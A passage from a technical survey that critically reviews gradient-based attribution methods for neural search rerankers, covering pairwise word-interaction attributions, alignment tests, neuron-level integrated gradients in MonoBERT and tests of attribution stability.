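| $xy$ | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| $(x+y)/2$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
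| $\min(x+y,1)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 |

The last column is the part of the score that depends on the two words being present together:

$$I=s(1,1)-s(0,1)-s(1,0)+s(0,0)$$

The score attributed to a pair is positive when each word needs the other, zero when they contribute independently, and negative when one can substitute for the other, as with two mentions of the same query term.

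With more words, single-word attributions also don't show which query word matched which document word. Suppose the query is "child vaccine" and the document contains "toddler" and "jab". A reranker that matches the words correctly might give two points each to child–toddler and vaccine–jab, while one that matches them wrongly might give two points each to child–jab and vaccine–toddler. Adding up each word's pair scores gives every word two points in both cases, so the heat maps are identical.

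Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee address this problem in *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) by applying IG twice. The IG attribution of word $i$ is itself a differentiable function of the input, so a second round of IG can divide it among all the words. The result, Integrated Hessians, is named after the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives. For two different features it is

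$$\Gamma_{ij}=(x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

All the entries, including those that pair a feature with itself, add up to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to classify film reviews, the method assigned a positive interaction to "not" and "bad" in "this movie was not bad", although the score for "bad" alone was negative.

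ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. Networks built from them are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero. Janizek and colleagues replace these units with a smooth approximation, which requires no retraining. BERT's activation function is already smooth.

For $s=xy$, Integrated Hessians gives 0.25 to each of the four cells, two of which pair a word with itself. Neither word adds to the score alone, so the whole score comes from their interaction. These self-terms therefore don't fit Janizek and colleagues' interpretation of a self-term as a word's main effect, with its interactions subtracted.

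### Grad-CAM on a grid of word pairs

MatchPyramid, a ranker that predates BERT, takes a grid of query and document word pairs as input and treats their matches as an image. *Interpreting Neural Ranking Models using Grad-CAM* (Choi, Choi and Rhee, 2020) uses this grid to explain the model's scores with Grad-CAM, a method from image classification.

Each cell $M_{ij}$ of the grid holds the similarity between the embeddings of query word $i$ and document word $j$. A convolutional network turns the grid into several feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern of matches, and a small network computes the score $S$ from them. Grad-CAM takes gradients at the last set of feature maps $A^k$ instead of at the input:

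$$\alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ is the average gradient over all $Z$ cells of map $k$. Grad-CAM multiplies each map by its weight, adds up the results, sets negative values to zero, and stretches the combined map to the size of the original grid by interpolating between neighbouring cells.

Each step loses information. Averaging gives a feature map a weight of zero if a match helps in one half of the document and hurts equally in the other. The ReLU discards all evidence against the document. Stretching the map spreads credit to neighbouring cells, even though adjacent words in a document may have little to do with each other. This spreading is reasonable in a photograph, where adjacent pixels usually belong to the same object.

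For the query "blood diseases that are sexually transmitted", the pair with the highest attribution was "diseases" and "infection", while the pair with the most similar embeddings was "diseases" and "blood". Choi and colleagues used such differences to list "filtered terms", document words that resemble a query word but contribute little, such as "insect" for the query "can hives be a sign of pregnancy". They interpret these lists as evidence that the ranker captures the user's intent. But the ReLU sets negative attributions to zero, so the map cannot show whether "insect" lowered the page's score or had no effect.

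Choi and colleagues then used the maps to choose snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows under a result. A simple generator picked the 20-word window with the most query words. Their Grad-CAM generator added each document word's total attribution, divided by 20, to that count. The two generators chose the same snippet for 83% of 5,000 relevant documents. From the other 837, the researchers selected ten pairs of markedly different snippets and showed them to 87 assessors, who preferred the Grad-CAM snippet 78.37% of the time.

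This measures usefulness rather than faithfulness, because the assessors judged which text answered the query better, and their task didn't depend on how MatchPyramid had computed its score. A method that found informative passages without using the ranker could have won by the same margin, while a perfectly faithful map of a bad ranker would probably have lost. Ten pairs chosen for their differences are also weak evidence of the average benefit.

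A statistical check in the same study has a similar gap. The attributions of relevant documents had a larger sum and a higher kurtosis (a measure of how much extreme values dominate a distribution) than those of non-relevant ones. But shuffling the cells of a map changes neither, so the check would have given the same result even if every attribution had been on the wrong pair of words.

### Integrated Jacobians for bi-encoders

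Bi-encoders have no internal grid of word pairs, but their scores are easy to divide among word pairs because they combine the two texts only in a dot product. In *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) worked out how to do this for models that use the same encoder for both texts.

IG can be applied to each number in a text vector separately. By completeness, the vector of text $a$, minus the vector of its baseline, is then a sum of one vector per token, $\sum_i u_i$. The other text gives $\sum_j v_j$ in the same way. If both baselines have a vector of zero, the score is

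$$e(a)\cdot e(b)=\Big(\sum_i u_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_j v_j\Big)=\sum_{i,j}u_i\cdot v_j$$

Each product $u_i\cdot v_j$ is one cell of the grid. The encoder's Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output number with respect to every input number. To get $u_i$, the method averages this Jacobian along the path from the baseline, then multiplies the average by the token's change from the baseline.

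As an example in two dimensions, suppose "shingles" contributes $(2,0)$ and "vaccine" contributes $(1,2)$ to the query vector, while "zoster" contributes $(1,0)$ and "jab" contributes $(0,1)$ to the document vector.

| | zoster | jab | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| shingles | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| vaccine | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The text vectors are $(3,2)$ and $(1,1)$, and their dot product is also 5.

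In the exact version, the sum of the cells is guaranteed to approach the score as the number of steps grows, and the remaining error can be measured, as with ordinary IG. Möller and colleagues call the attributions provably correct and faithful, but here too the guarantee covers only the sum.

The guarantee requires a baseline that scores zero against every text. Möller and colleagues used padding as the baseline and subtracted its vector from all text vectors, so that padding maps to zero. They also replaced cosine similarity with a dot product, because cosine similarity is undefined for a zero vector. Both changes alter the scores, so the model needs fine-tuning before it works well again. The exact attributions therefore describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

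On a sentence-similarity benchmark, the best adjusted model's rank correlation with human ratings was 85.9 out of 100, compared with 87.6 for its standard counterpart. Möller and colleagues consider this a modest loss. Both figures use cosine similarity, but the attributions add up to the dot product, and with that measure the adjusted model reached only 82.6.

Attributing scores to the input words themselves was also difficult. For that model, 50 steps reduced the error to about 0.005 at layer 9, but layer 7 needed 1,000 steps, and errors for shallower layers had not begun to converge after 2,500. At layer 9, the vector at the position of "coffee" already contains information from the rest of its sentence, so a cell there pairs two words in context. A RoBERTa-based model of the same depth did better, with an error of about 0.01 at the input after 2,500 steps.

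The grids kept negative values, which made up 38% of the attributions at layer 11, so showing only the brightest cells is risky. The top 5% of pairs added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points, because large positive and negative values cancel. That deviation fell below 5% only when at least 78% of all pairs were included.

For unmodified models, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, keep the original score and accept an approximation. The cells then add up to the interaction effect of the two whole texts:

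$$\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}=f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b)$$

Here $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the baselines. If the last three terms are close to zero, the sum is close to the score. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) write in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that the approximate attributions correlate "sufficiently" with the exact ones, but they give no figure. A good correlation would mean that the two versions order the pairs similarly, but the cells might still not add up to the score.

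The three terms are not always small. CLIP compares images with captions, so its baselines are a black image and a row of padding, which may well score low together. But when the same encoder processes two texts and the score is their cosine similarity, two equally long rows of padding have identical vectors and score 1. Suppose the real texts score 0.80 and each scores 0.30 against padding. The cells then add up to $0.80-0.30-0.30+1=1.20$. Computing the three terms takes far less work than computing the attributions, and anyone who shows such a grid should report them.

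Computing the Jacobians takes a lot of time and memory. According to Opitz and colleagues, it requires two backward passes per dimension of the text vector, or 1,536 for 768 dimensions. For a full 512-token BERT input, one Jacobian has about 302 million entries and takes up 1.2 gigabytes in single precision.

*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced BiLRP for images. The method builds the same kind of grid, but uses the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation instead of integration. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) tested BiLRP on a model trained to judge similarity by matching nouns, so the correct pairs were known. The attributions' average cosine similarity to the correct grid was 0.81 for BiLRP, 0.67 for a plain comparison of token embeddings, which uses no derivatives, and 0.62 for Hessian × product, the pairwise counterpart of gradient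 × input, which takes second derivatives only at the actual input.

### Testing alignments by deletion and substitution

An alignment links part of a query to the part of a document that answers it. For the query "Where is SIGIR 2022" and the document "SIGIR 2022 will be held in Madrid", a good alignment links "where is" to "in Madrid". Kim, Rahimi and Allan (2022), in *Alignment Rationale for Query-Document Relevance*, looked for a way to test whether a BERT ranker relies on such links.

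Deleting the rest of the query and comparing the document's scores with and without "in Madrid" doesn't work as a test. Deleting "SIGIR 2022" leaves the query "Where is", for which the ranker already scores the document as irrelevant, so removing "in Madrid" can't make the document irrelevant.

Kim and colleagues therefore replaced the rest of the query instead of deleting it. The query might become "Where is CIKM 2022", with "CIKM 2022" added to the document so that the replacement still has a match. The replacement could be any phrase of one to four words from the collection, as long as the ranker did not score the phrase alone as relevant to the new query.

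An alignment is sufficient if the linked document words are enough to satisfy the part of the query they are linked to, and necessary if removing those words, or random portions of them, makes the document irrelevant. Each criterion had a yes/no form with a threshold of 0.5 and a continuous form that used the change in the ranker's probability.

To compare the tests, Kim and colleagues needed alignments of known quality. They assumed that linking a query word to the same word in the document is better, on average, than linking it to random words. The table shows how often each alignment was rated better under each test, across 3,176 cases from 50 queries.

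| Test | Exact match preferred | Random preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity, yes/no, deletion | 13% | 0% | 87% |
| Necessity, yes/no, substitution | 66% | 2% | 32% |
| Sufficiency, yes/no, deletion | 78% | 0% | 22% |
| Sufficiency, yes/no, substitution | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| Necessity, continuous, deletion | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| Necessity, continuous, substitution | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| Sufficiency, continuous, either way | 97% | 3% | 0% |
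| Blocking attention, continuous | 50% | 50% | 0% |

With substitution, the yes/no necessity test distinguished the alignments in 68% of cases, up from 13% with deletion. Under deletion, 87% of the random alignments passed the test because the ranker rejected nearly everything once the query was cut down. Substitution reduced that to 33%.

The advantage almost disappears in the continuous tests. Many of the ties that deletion produced were between two probabilities near zero, and comparing the exact values usually favoured exact matches. Substitution is still the better design, because it measures changes in a document that the ranker scores as relevant. Kim and colleagues concluded that most of their tests can be used to compare two alignment methods, but not to judge reliably whether a single alignment is good.

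The study evaluated tests, not gradient methods. Its standard also favours exact matching, so a test that only rewarded words shared by the query and document would have done very well. A neural ranker most needs explaining when it links phrases that share no words, such as "where is" and "in Madrid".

The test in the last row of the table blocks attention between query and document except within the aligned pairs. It did no better than chance and tended to favour alignments containing full stops or question marks. Kim and colleagues suggest that the ranker may combine information from matching words at these tokens, without the words attending to each other directly.

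### What is harder in a cross-encoder

Integrated Jacobians work because each text's vector depends only on that text. This is no longer true in a cross-encoder after the first layer. In a 2026 study of three BERT-based cross-encoders, Vast and colleagues found that information flows both ways between query and document from the early layers on, while each is still building up its own context. Relevance information then gathers in the query tokens before it reaches CLS. At layer 9, a cell would pair a "query" vector and a "document" vector that each already contain information from the other text.

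Attributing to the input embeddings avoids that confusion, and the formula for the interaction effect holds for any differentiable model with two inputs. One can integrate the mixed second derivatives of the score over a path for the query and a path for the document. Without separate encoders, the double integral doesn't split into two single ones, so fifty steps per text mean 2,500 combinations instead of 100 points. Each combination takes one second-derivative pass per query token to fill that token's row of the grid, so a query of eight tokens takes 20,000 passes for a single document.

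The total can also be hard to interpret. With the averages from the monoBERT padding experiment described earlier, the terms for the real pair and for the padded query cancel, so the cells would add up to $0.21-g$, where $g$ is the average for a real query with a padded document. The total would therefore depend mostly on how monoBERT scores a query with no document.

Other approaches avoid part of this computation. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) measures how one token affects another token's AttnLRP attribution in Gemma 3 language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The method doesn't need separate encoders, so it could in principle be applied to a reranker built on such a model. The paper tested how highly the method ranked token pairs that people had marked as important, so the results are evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

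*Discovering Biases in Information Retrieval Models Using Relevance Thesaurus as Global Explanation* (2024) trains a second model to imitate a cross-encoder. The second model splits each query into two parts, scores each part against a selection of document words, and adds the two scores. After training, it can score a single query word against a single document word. However, these scores describe the second model rather than the cross-encoder, and because the second model adds the scores of the two parts, it cannot reproduce an effect that depends on both parts together.

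Another option is to change the reranker, as Vast, Morand and colleagues (2026) did in *MICE* by retraining small cross-encoders with some attention blocked. For one based on MiniLM, preventing document tokens from attending to the query in all 12 layers lowered the average nDCG@10 on MS MARCO and two TREC sets only from 0.638 to 0.630. Keeping the two texts fully separate for the first four layers as well lowered it to 0.626. Both versions beat the original on BEIR. A second model, Ettin-32M, kept most of its accuracy on familiar data but fell from 0.483 to 0.428 on BEIR when the texts stayed separate for six of its ten layers.

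In such a model, a vector at the last layer that processes the two texts separately contains information from only one of them, so a grid computed there would at least pair query words with document words. The experiments were about speed, and the researchers did not compute such a grid. The results also do not show that an ordinary cross-encoder ignores the blocked connections, because a model that can learn to do without a connection may still use it when it is available.

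Even correct scores for pairs of words can fail to show that a match depends on two query words together. Suppose a reranker gives the document word "frankfurter" one point if the query contains both "hot" and "dog", and nothing for either word alone. Integrating over both paths gives 0.5 to each of the pairs hot–frankfurter and dog–frankfurter, the same scores as if the reranker gave half a point for each query word separately. Treating "hot dog" as a single unit solves the problem in this case, but it requires knowing which words belong together before computing the attributions.

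## What gradient attributions have shown about rerankers

Some researchers have used gradient attributions to draw general conclusions about how rerankers work, for example that much of BERT's attention goes to tokens it makes little use of. An average over thousands of passages can support such a claim, though a heat map of one passage can't. But averaging doesn't remove an error that affects every passage, such as one caused by a poor baseline. Anand and colleagues advise caution about any such conclusion unless the attribution method has been rigorously evaluated, so it matters whether an experiment without gradients leads to the same conclusion.

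### Attention weights and integrated gradients disagree

Zhan, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of BERT in Document Ranking*, compared IG with attention weights, which some researchers also treat as explanations. They divided the input into special tokens (CLS and SEP), query tokens, document tokens and full stops, and computed each group's share under both measures. The special tokens and full stops received a large part of the attention, but attention and IG attributions correlated negatively. They concluded that BERT puts surplus attention on tokens that occur in nearly every document and carry little information about relevance.

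Vast and colleagues describe the model in their 2026 study as the 24-layer MonoBERT-large, but their published code loads a 12-layer BERT-base reranker trained on MS MARCO. Their finding is an average over many query-passage pairs.

Part of the disagreement could come from the baseline. IG gives CLS and SEP zero attribution at the input embeddings because padding the query or the passage leaves these tokens unchanged. Zhan and colleagues also computed attributions at later layers, where the vectors at these positions depend on the text that padding replaces and can therefore receive attribution. Full stops can receive attribution even at the input embeddings, because padding the passage replaces them.

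Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied a BERT-large reranker on 100 MS MARCO queries in *Understanding the Behaviors of BERT in Ranking*. Stop words such as "the" received as much attention as other words, but removing them had no effect on MRR. Removing the CLS and SEP markers lowered MRR by 15%. Qiao and colleagues suggest that BERT uses these markers to tell the query from the passage. If so, a token can be necessary without holding any evidence of relevance.

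Zhan and colleagues also trained small classifiers to judge relevance from the vectors at one kind of token. Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024), in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, report that these classifiers detected no strong relevance signal at SEP. For BERT in general, *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to SEP, while the gradient of the output with respect to that attention becomes very small from layer 5 on. The proposed explanation is that SEP serves as a "no-op", because an attention head's weights must add up to 1 even when the pattern it responds to is absent, and SEP is always present to receive them. This second result also relies on gradients, so it supports IG less strongly than the classifier result does.

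### A BM25 score inserted as text

A BERT reranker normally doesn't see the BM25 scores used to select its candidate passages. In *Injecting the BM25 Score as Text Improves BERT-Based Re-rankers*, Askari, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2023) trained rerankers with the score inserted as text between the query and the passage. The best format was a whole number equal to about twice the BM25 score. All four BERT-family cross-encoders they tried became more accurate. For BERT-base, MRR@10 on MS MARCO rose from 0.342 to 0.364.

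Their example is the query "what is the shingles jab?" A reranker trained without the number ranked a passage about roofing shingles first and the relevant passage about the vaccine 104th. One trained with the number ranked the vaccine passage first and the roofing passage 69th. In IG heat maps of the second reranker, the numbers stood out in both passages (22 in the vaccine passage and 11 in the roofing passage).

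The number may have moved the vaccine passage up 103 places, but the two models compared were trained separately and may differ in other ways. A direct test would use the same reranker and passage and change only the 22 to an 11. Askari and colleagues report no such test.

Beyond the single example, they ran IG on the top 1,000 BM25 passages for each of 100 random queries, 100,000 pairs in all, and ranked the words of each input by the absolute value of their attributions. The number most often ranked third.

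That is a much better basis for a general claim, but the median rank would have been more informative than the most common one. Queries and passages in MS MARCO together average about 80 words, so rank 3 could be the most common even if the number held it in only slightly more than one pair in 80. Absolute values also don't show whether high numbers raised scores and low numbers reduced them, as they should if the reranker uses the number sensibly. Since a query has about one known relevant passage among its 1,000 candidates, the result mostly describes how the model treats passages it ought to reject. The study also doesn't specify a baseline for the calculation.

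Some of the supporting evidence doesn't depend on IG. Askari and colleagues hid every passage word that wasn't in the query, which forced the rerankers to rely on exact matches. The BERT-base model with the number then outperformed both the ordinary reranker and BM25. With full passages, that model and BM25 shared 40% of the relevant passages in the top ten, compared with 37% for the ordinary reranker and BM25. These results and the gains in accuracy make it likely that the rerankers use the number, but how much they use it is still unclear.

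### Title words in an adapted bi-encoder

Yüksel used IG to compare bi-encoders before and after adapting them to a new subject. Bi-encoders are first-stage models, so the results bear on rerankers only indirectly. The adaptation method, GPL, generates queries for documents in the new collection, scores the query-document pairs with a cross-encoder, and trains the bi-encoder to imitate the scores. It raised nDCG@10 from 0.651 to 0.716 on TREC-COVID, a biomedical collection, and from 0.267 to 0.368 on FiQA, which covers finance.

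Yüksel explained a ranking by padding the query and the document in turn, as described earlier, and adding up each word's attributions over the top 25 documents. For a question about investing in gold, "hedge" and "gold" became more prominent after adaptation. These totals favour words that occur often. A word with an attribution of 0.1 in all 25 documents totals 2.5 and outranks a word with an attribution of 1 in two documents, which totals 2. A word's total can also differ in sign from its attribution in a single document. Before adaptation, "gold" had a positive attribution in the example document but was among the negative words for the ranking.

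These word lists come from a small sample of queries, but the result for titles covers every TREC-COVID query. For each query, Yüksel picked a random relevant document and added up the attributions of its title words. The total was clearly negative for the original model and positive for the adapted one.

One explanation is that the adapted model relies more on titles. MS MARCO passages have no titles, whereas GPL placed the title at the start of every TREC-COVID document during training. Yüksel also suggests that the model may instead have learned to rely on the beginning of a text, whatever it contains. Moving the title to the end and rescoring the document would help distinguish these explanations. Yüksel reports no such test and notes that there is no standard quantitative way to evaluate IG attributions.

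The study also reports that CLS and SEP had no attributions, "as expected", but the padded baseline alone could explain that.

### Attributing a score to neurons

Attributions to words can't show how the network combines them. Neuron integrated gradients (NIG), which appeared earlier in a paired form, apply IG to the network's internal units instead. For a single input and a model output $P$, the attribution of a unit $y$ with activation $\gamma_y(t)$ is

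$$\text{NIG}^y=\int_0^1\frac{\partial P}{\partial\gamma_y(t)}\,\frac{d\gamma_y(t)}{dt}\,dt$$

A unit gets an attribution only if it affects the output at a point on the path where its activation is also changing.

Suppose the score is $3h_1-h_2+h_3$, and that $h_1=2t$, $h_2=t^2$ and $h_3=5$ along the path from $t=0$ to $t=1$. The attributions are 6, −1 and 0, which add up to the score's rise of 5. Setting $h_3$ to zero would lower the score by 5, but its attribution is 0 because it never changes, so NIG and removal measure different things. An attribution of 0 is sensible for ranking if $h_3$ adds 5 to every document's score, since the order would be the same without it. In BERT, skip connections carry information past most units, so the attributions of one layer's units needn't add up to the whole change in score.

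Vast and colleagues applied NIG to MonoBERT-large in 2024, treating the outputs of the linear operations in each layer as neurons, roughly 200,000 in all. For each neuron, they summed the attributions over all the tokens of an input and averaged the sums over many inputs, separately for pairs that the model correctly classified as relevant and as non-relevant. They did this for MS MARCO and seven datasets from other domains. Within each dataset, the most important neurons for the two labels hardly overlapped.

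### What happened when the selected neurons were removed

The 2024 study also includes the most direct check on gradient attributions in a reranker described so far. Vast and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero and reranked lists that each contained a relevant passage and 20 others retrieved by BM25. They used queries from MS MARCO and from five datasets in LoTTE, a benchmark covering subjects such as technology and lifestyle. They had not used any LoTTE data to select the neurons. As a control, they zeroed the same number of random neurons in the same layers and averaged the results over 50 runs.

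The table gives the percentage fall in nDCG@10 when they selected neurons from the top 1%. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Neurons set to zero | MS MARCO | LoTTE average |
|---|---|---|
| "Non-relevant", from MS MARCO | 52.1 | 48.4 |
| "Relevant", from MS MARCO | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Both labels averaged, from MS MARCO | 37.4 | 33.7 |
| "Non-relevant", shared by all datasets | 12.2 | 8.7 |
| "Non-relevant", shared by all datasets except MS MARCO | 10.2 | 8.4 |
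| "Relevant", shared by all datasets | 3.7 | −0.3 |
| Both labels averaged over all datasets | 11.2 | 9.8 |
| Random | −0.1 | −0.9 |

The top row differs greatly from the random control. Removing even 0.1% of neurons, about 200, lowered nDCG@10 by 42.9% on MS MARCO and 35.6% on LoTTE when they were the "non-relevant" ones. NIG can clearly identify neurons that matter for ranking.

A high attribution doesn't necessarily mean that a neuron matters. Removing the "relevant" neurons reduced performance far less, and Vast and colleagues don't explain why. Removing the neurons shared by all datasets also had weak effects, though one might expect them to be the core of the model's ranking ability. Those sets are smaller, because a neuron has to be in the top 1% for every dataset, so comparing them with the top row isn't fair. But the average over all datasets does select a full 1%, and removing those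 neurons lowered nDCG@10 by only about a tenth.

The results don't support a separation by domain either. Vast and colleagues argue that MonoBERT has neurons dedicated to unfamiliar data. If so, removing neurons chosen from the unfamiliar datasets should hurt performance on LoTTE more than on MS MARCO, but it hurt performance on MS MARCO slightly more. The neurons chosen from MS MARCO were almost as important on LoTTE as on MS MARCO itself.

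### Three stages of relevance prediction

In 2026, Vast and colleagues extended the work to three cross-encoders: MiniLM (12 layers, 33 million parameters), MonoBERT-base (12 layers, 110 million) and MonoBERT-large (24 layers, 340 million). They used four TREC Deep Learning sets and six datasets from outside the training domain. They applied the paired formula given earlier, now to attention weights and feed-forward neurons. They didn't prune the selected units this time, so the 2024 results support the new attributions only indirectly.

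They split each attention matrix according to the parts of the input (CLS, query, the SEP after the query, document, final SEP) to see which parts receive information from which. They compared the NIG results with those of a learned mask on attention and with experiments that blocked attention directly. All three models roughly followed the three stages outlined earlier. Tokens exchange information within and between the query and document, then the query tokens gather information, and the last few layers transfer information to CLS. The information that reaches CLS comes mostly from the query tokens in MiniLM, and from both query and document tokens in the MonoBERT models.

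The early exchange between the query and document partly contradicts Zhan and colleagues' proposal that the model first builds up context within each text, without attention between them. Vast and colleagues also found that some attention heads respond to identical tokens in the query and document, while others, generally in later layers, respond to different tokens with related meanings. Work by other researchers supports the choice of heads in MiniLM. Eight of the ten heads with the highest NIG attributions were among the "matching heads" those researchers had identified by path patching, a method that intervenes in the network.

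The models differ more in how CLS collects relevance information. Vast and colleagues fed the CLS vector from each layer to the model's final classifier. The classifier's output was about the same for relevant and irrelevant passages up to layer 7 in MiniLM and layer 18 in MonoBERT-large, but differed from about layer 3 onward in MonoBERT-base. This measure is rough because the classifier wasn't trained on vectors from earlier layers. The MonoBERT-large result is similar to that of Jiang and colleagues (2021), who used a different method and found that CLS in a BERT reranker gathers evidence mainly after layer 16.

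In MonoBERT-base, blocking all attention from CLS to the other tokens reduced accuracy only when the block extended into the last few layers. This seems to conflict with the earlier result, but the two are compatible if CLS receives relevance information early and can get it again later. A unit or connection can then carry real information without being necessary.

### Do different domains use different units?

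In MiniLM, largely the same units ranked in the top 1% on every dataset outside the training domain, while almost no unit in either MonoBERT model did. Vast and colleagues infer that MiniLM has a more consistent mechanism.

However, an empty intersection of six sets is weaker evidence than it looks. If each unit in the top 1% for one dataset had an independent 50% chance of being in the top 1% for each of the other five, only $0.5^5$, or about 3%, of those units would be in all six sets, even though any two sets shared half their members. Small random differences could produce this pattern if many units in a large model have nearly equal attributions.

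Vast and colleagues also report units that were important for all six outside datasets but not for all ten datasets together. In MonoBERT-large, most of these were attention heads in the second half of the network. This doesn't show that the training domain is special, because adding any four datasets can shrink an intersection but never enlarge it. Showing that would require leaving out four other datasets instead and checking that the intersection grows less. The 2024 study avoided this problem by comparing pairs of datasets, and the outside datasets did share more neurons with each other than with MS MARCO. But the pattern was clear only after Vast and colleagues set aside two of the seven, NFCorpus and Robust04.

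In the experiments that blocked attention, behaviour was mostly similar in and out of domain. Vast and colleagues say the role of MonoBERT's apparently domain-specific units remains unclear.

### Important transfers that seem to carry nothing

In the 2026 study, NIG marked attention from SEP to the query as important in both MonoBERT models. This would normally mean that SEP was collecting information from the query for later use, but other evidence suggests that SEP holds little or no information about relevance. Vast and colleagues conclude that NIG doesn't always identify the neurons that are meaningful for modelling relevance.

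One of their arguments is that if SEP had received useful information, later layers should process it there, but feed-forward neurons at SEP had low attributions compared with those at CLS, query and document positions. This is limited evidence because they are using NIG to cast doubt on NIG.

Blocking attention is a better test. Vast and colleagues set all attention weights within and between the query and document to zero in every layer. The SEP and CLS tokens could still collect information from both texts, but on the TREC sets both MonoBERT models ranked no better than random. Outside the training domain, the models kept part of their accuracy, which Vast and colleagues attribute to CLS.

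They also stopped CLS from attending to the query and document, so relevance information could reach it only through SEP. MonoBERT-large then ranked worse than random, while MonoBERT-base stayed above random, which makes the counterexample clearer for the large model. In the base model, SEP may store some relevance information that normally makes little difference because CLS gets stronger signals directly. Even for the large model, "no information" may be too strong, since reversing a ranking that is reliably worse than random could improve it.

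Vast and colleagues found a leak in these experiments when they tested MiniLM. They blocked CLS from attending to anything except itself in every layer, which should have left the model no way to distinguish one passage from another. MiniLM still kept about 80% of its original nDCG@10, whereas a random order would keep roughly a third.

The leak occurs because Vast and colleagues set weights to zero after the softmax without rescaling the rest. Suppose CLS gives itself a weight of 0.9 when a passage attracts little of its attention, and 0.3 when a passage attracts a lot. Blocking the passage leaves that weight unchanged, so it still depends on the hidden text. They think the leak is smaller in their other experiments, where more tokens remain visible, but it could still account for some of the accuracy that MonoBERT-base kept when SEP was its only relay.

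Vast and colleagues followed up on the leak by testing one query with one unrelated passage, blocking all other attention and setting CLS's weight on itself by hand. As they raised this weight from 0 to 1, MiniLM's predicted probability of relevance rose too, with a correlation of 0.92. In MonoBERT-large the correlation was 0.14. They suggest that MiniLM detects signs that a passage is *not* relevant and otherwise tends to classify it as relevant. One pair is weak evidence, but across datasets some MiniLM heads also attended more strongly between query and passage when the passage was irrelevant. The contrast with MonoBERT fits poorly with the 2024 pruning results, in which removing the "non-relevant" neurons hurt MonoBERT-large most.

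Vast and colleagues think SEP acts as an attention sink, which takes up surplus attention and weakens other transfers. They also suspect MonoBERT has more parameters than it needs and has learned several ways of doing the same thing, which would spread the attributions over redundant routes.

NIG's measure of influence could be correct even if the sink explanation is true. A token's vector supplies content to other tokens' weighted averages and also helps determine how much weight it gets in them. For example, if a query token gives a weight of 0.6 to a matching word with a value of 10 and 0.4 to SEP with a value of 0, the average is 6. If SEP's vector changes so that its weight falls to 0.1, the average rises to 9, although SEP still contributes no content. Information flowing into SEP could change the score in this way even if SEP passes no information about relevance to later layers.

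If this is what happens in MonoBERT, the attribution correctly shows that the transfer affects the score, but it is a mistake to read the transfer as a flow of relevance information. Vast and colleagues similarly say that the softmax makes NIG results for attention hard to interpret on their own. One could test this by replacing the content that SEP supplies with its average over many inputs, keeping the attention weights fixed. If the ranking did not change, SEP's content would not matter, and any remaining influence would have to come from the weights.

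## Testing whether the attributions are stable

Findings about SEP tokens or title words depend on the assumption that the underlying attributions would stay much the same if the analysis were repeated after a trivial change. A stability test checks this for one query and one document by making such a change and repeating the analysis.

1. Record the relevance score, the document's rank, its margins over its neighbours in the ranking, and the saliency map.
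2. Change one thing that should not matter, such as replacing a word with a synonym.
3. Rerun the reranker. Keep the case only if the rank is the same and the score has moved by much less than those margins.
4. Compute the map again with the same settings, apart from any setting under test, and match each word with its counterpart in the first map.
5. Compare the two maps.

Without step 3, a change in the saliency map might only reflect a change in the output. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to GPT-2, comparing explanations only when the model's output is unchanged. Even shuffling the passages in a listwise prompt often changes the scores, so step 3 would exclude many of those cases.

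A difference between the maps means different things depending on what changed.

| Change | What stays the same | What a different map means |
|---|---|---|
| More integration steps | Model and text | The first map contained numerical error |
| New random noise in SmoothGrad | Model and text | The average used too few samples |
| Synonym or paraphrase | Model | The gradients differ between the two texts, and perhaps the model's reasons do too |
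| Another training seed | Text | The two trained models differ |

Only the first two rows can show on their own that the explanation is at fault. Step 4 is also difficult after a paraphrase because many words have no counterpart, so comparing the totals for whole sentences is safer.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses "stability" differently, to mean how often a model's prediction stays the same when features are added to those an explanation selected.

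### Comparing two maps

Suppose the query is "shingles vaccine schedule" and a document reads "Adults need two doses of the shingles jab, months apart". Replacing "jab" with "shot" leaves the score at 6.6, and IG from a baseline that scores zero gives these attributions, with zero for all other words.

| Word | With "jab" | Rank | With "shot" | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shingles | 3.0 | 1 | 3.1 | 1 |
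| jab / shot | 1.2 | 2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| doses | 1.0 | 3 | 1.1 | 2 |
| two | 0.9 | 4 | 1.0 | 3 |
| months | 0.4 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| adults | 0.1 | 6 | 0.1 | 6 |

Top-k overlap compares only the $k$ highest-scoring words. With $k=3$, the two maps share "shingles" and "doses" out of four distinct words, so their Jaccard overlap (shared words divided by distinct words across both lists) is 2/4, or 0.5. Two random choices of three words from six would have an average overlap of 0.37.

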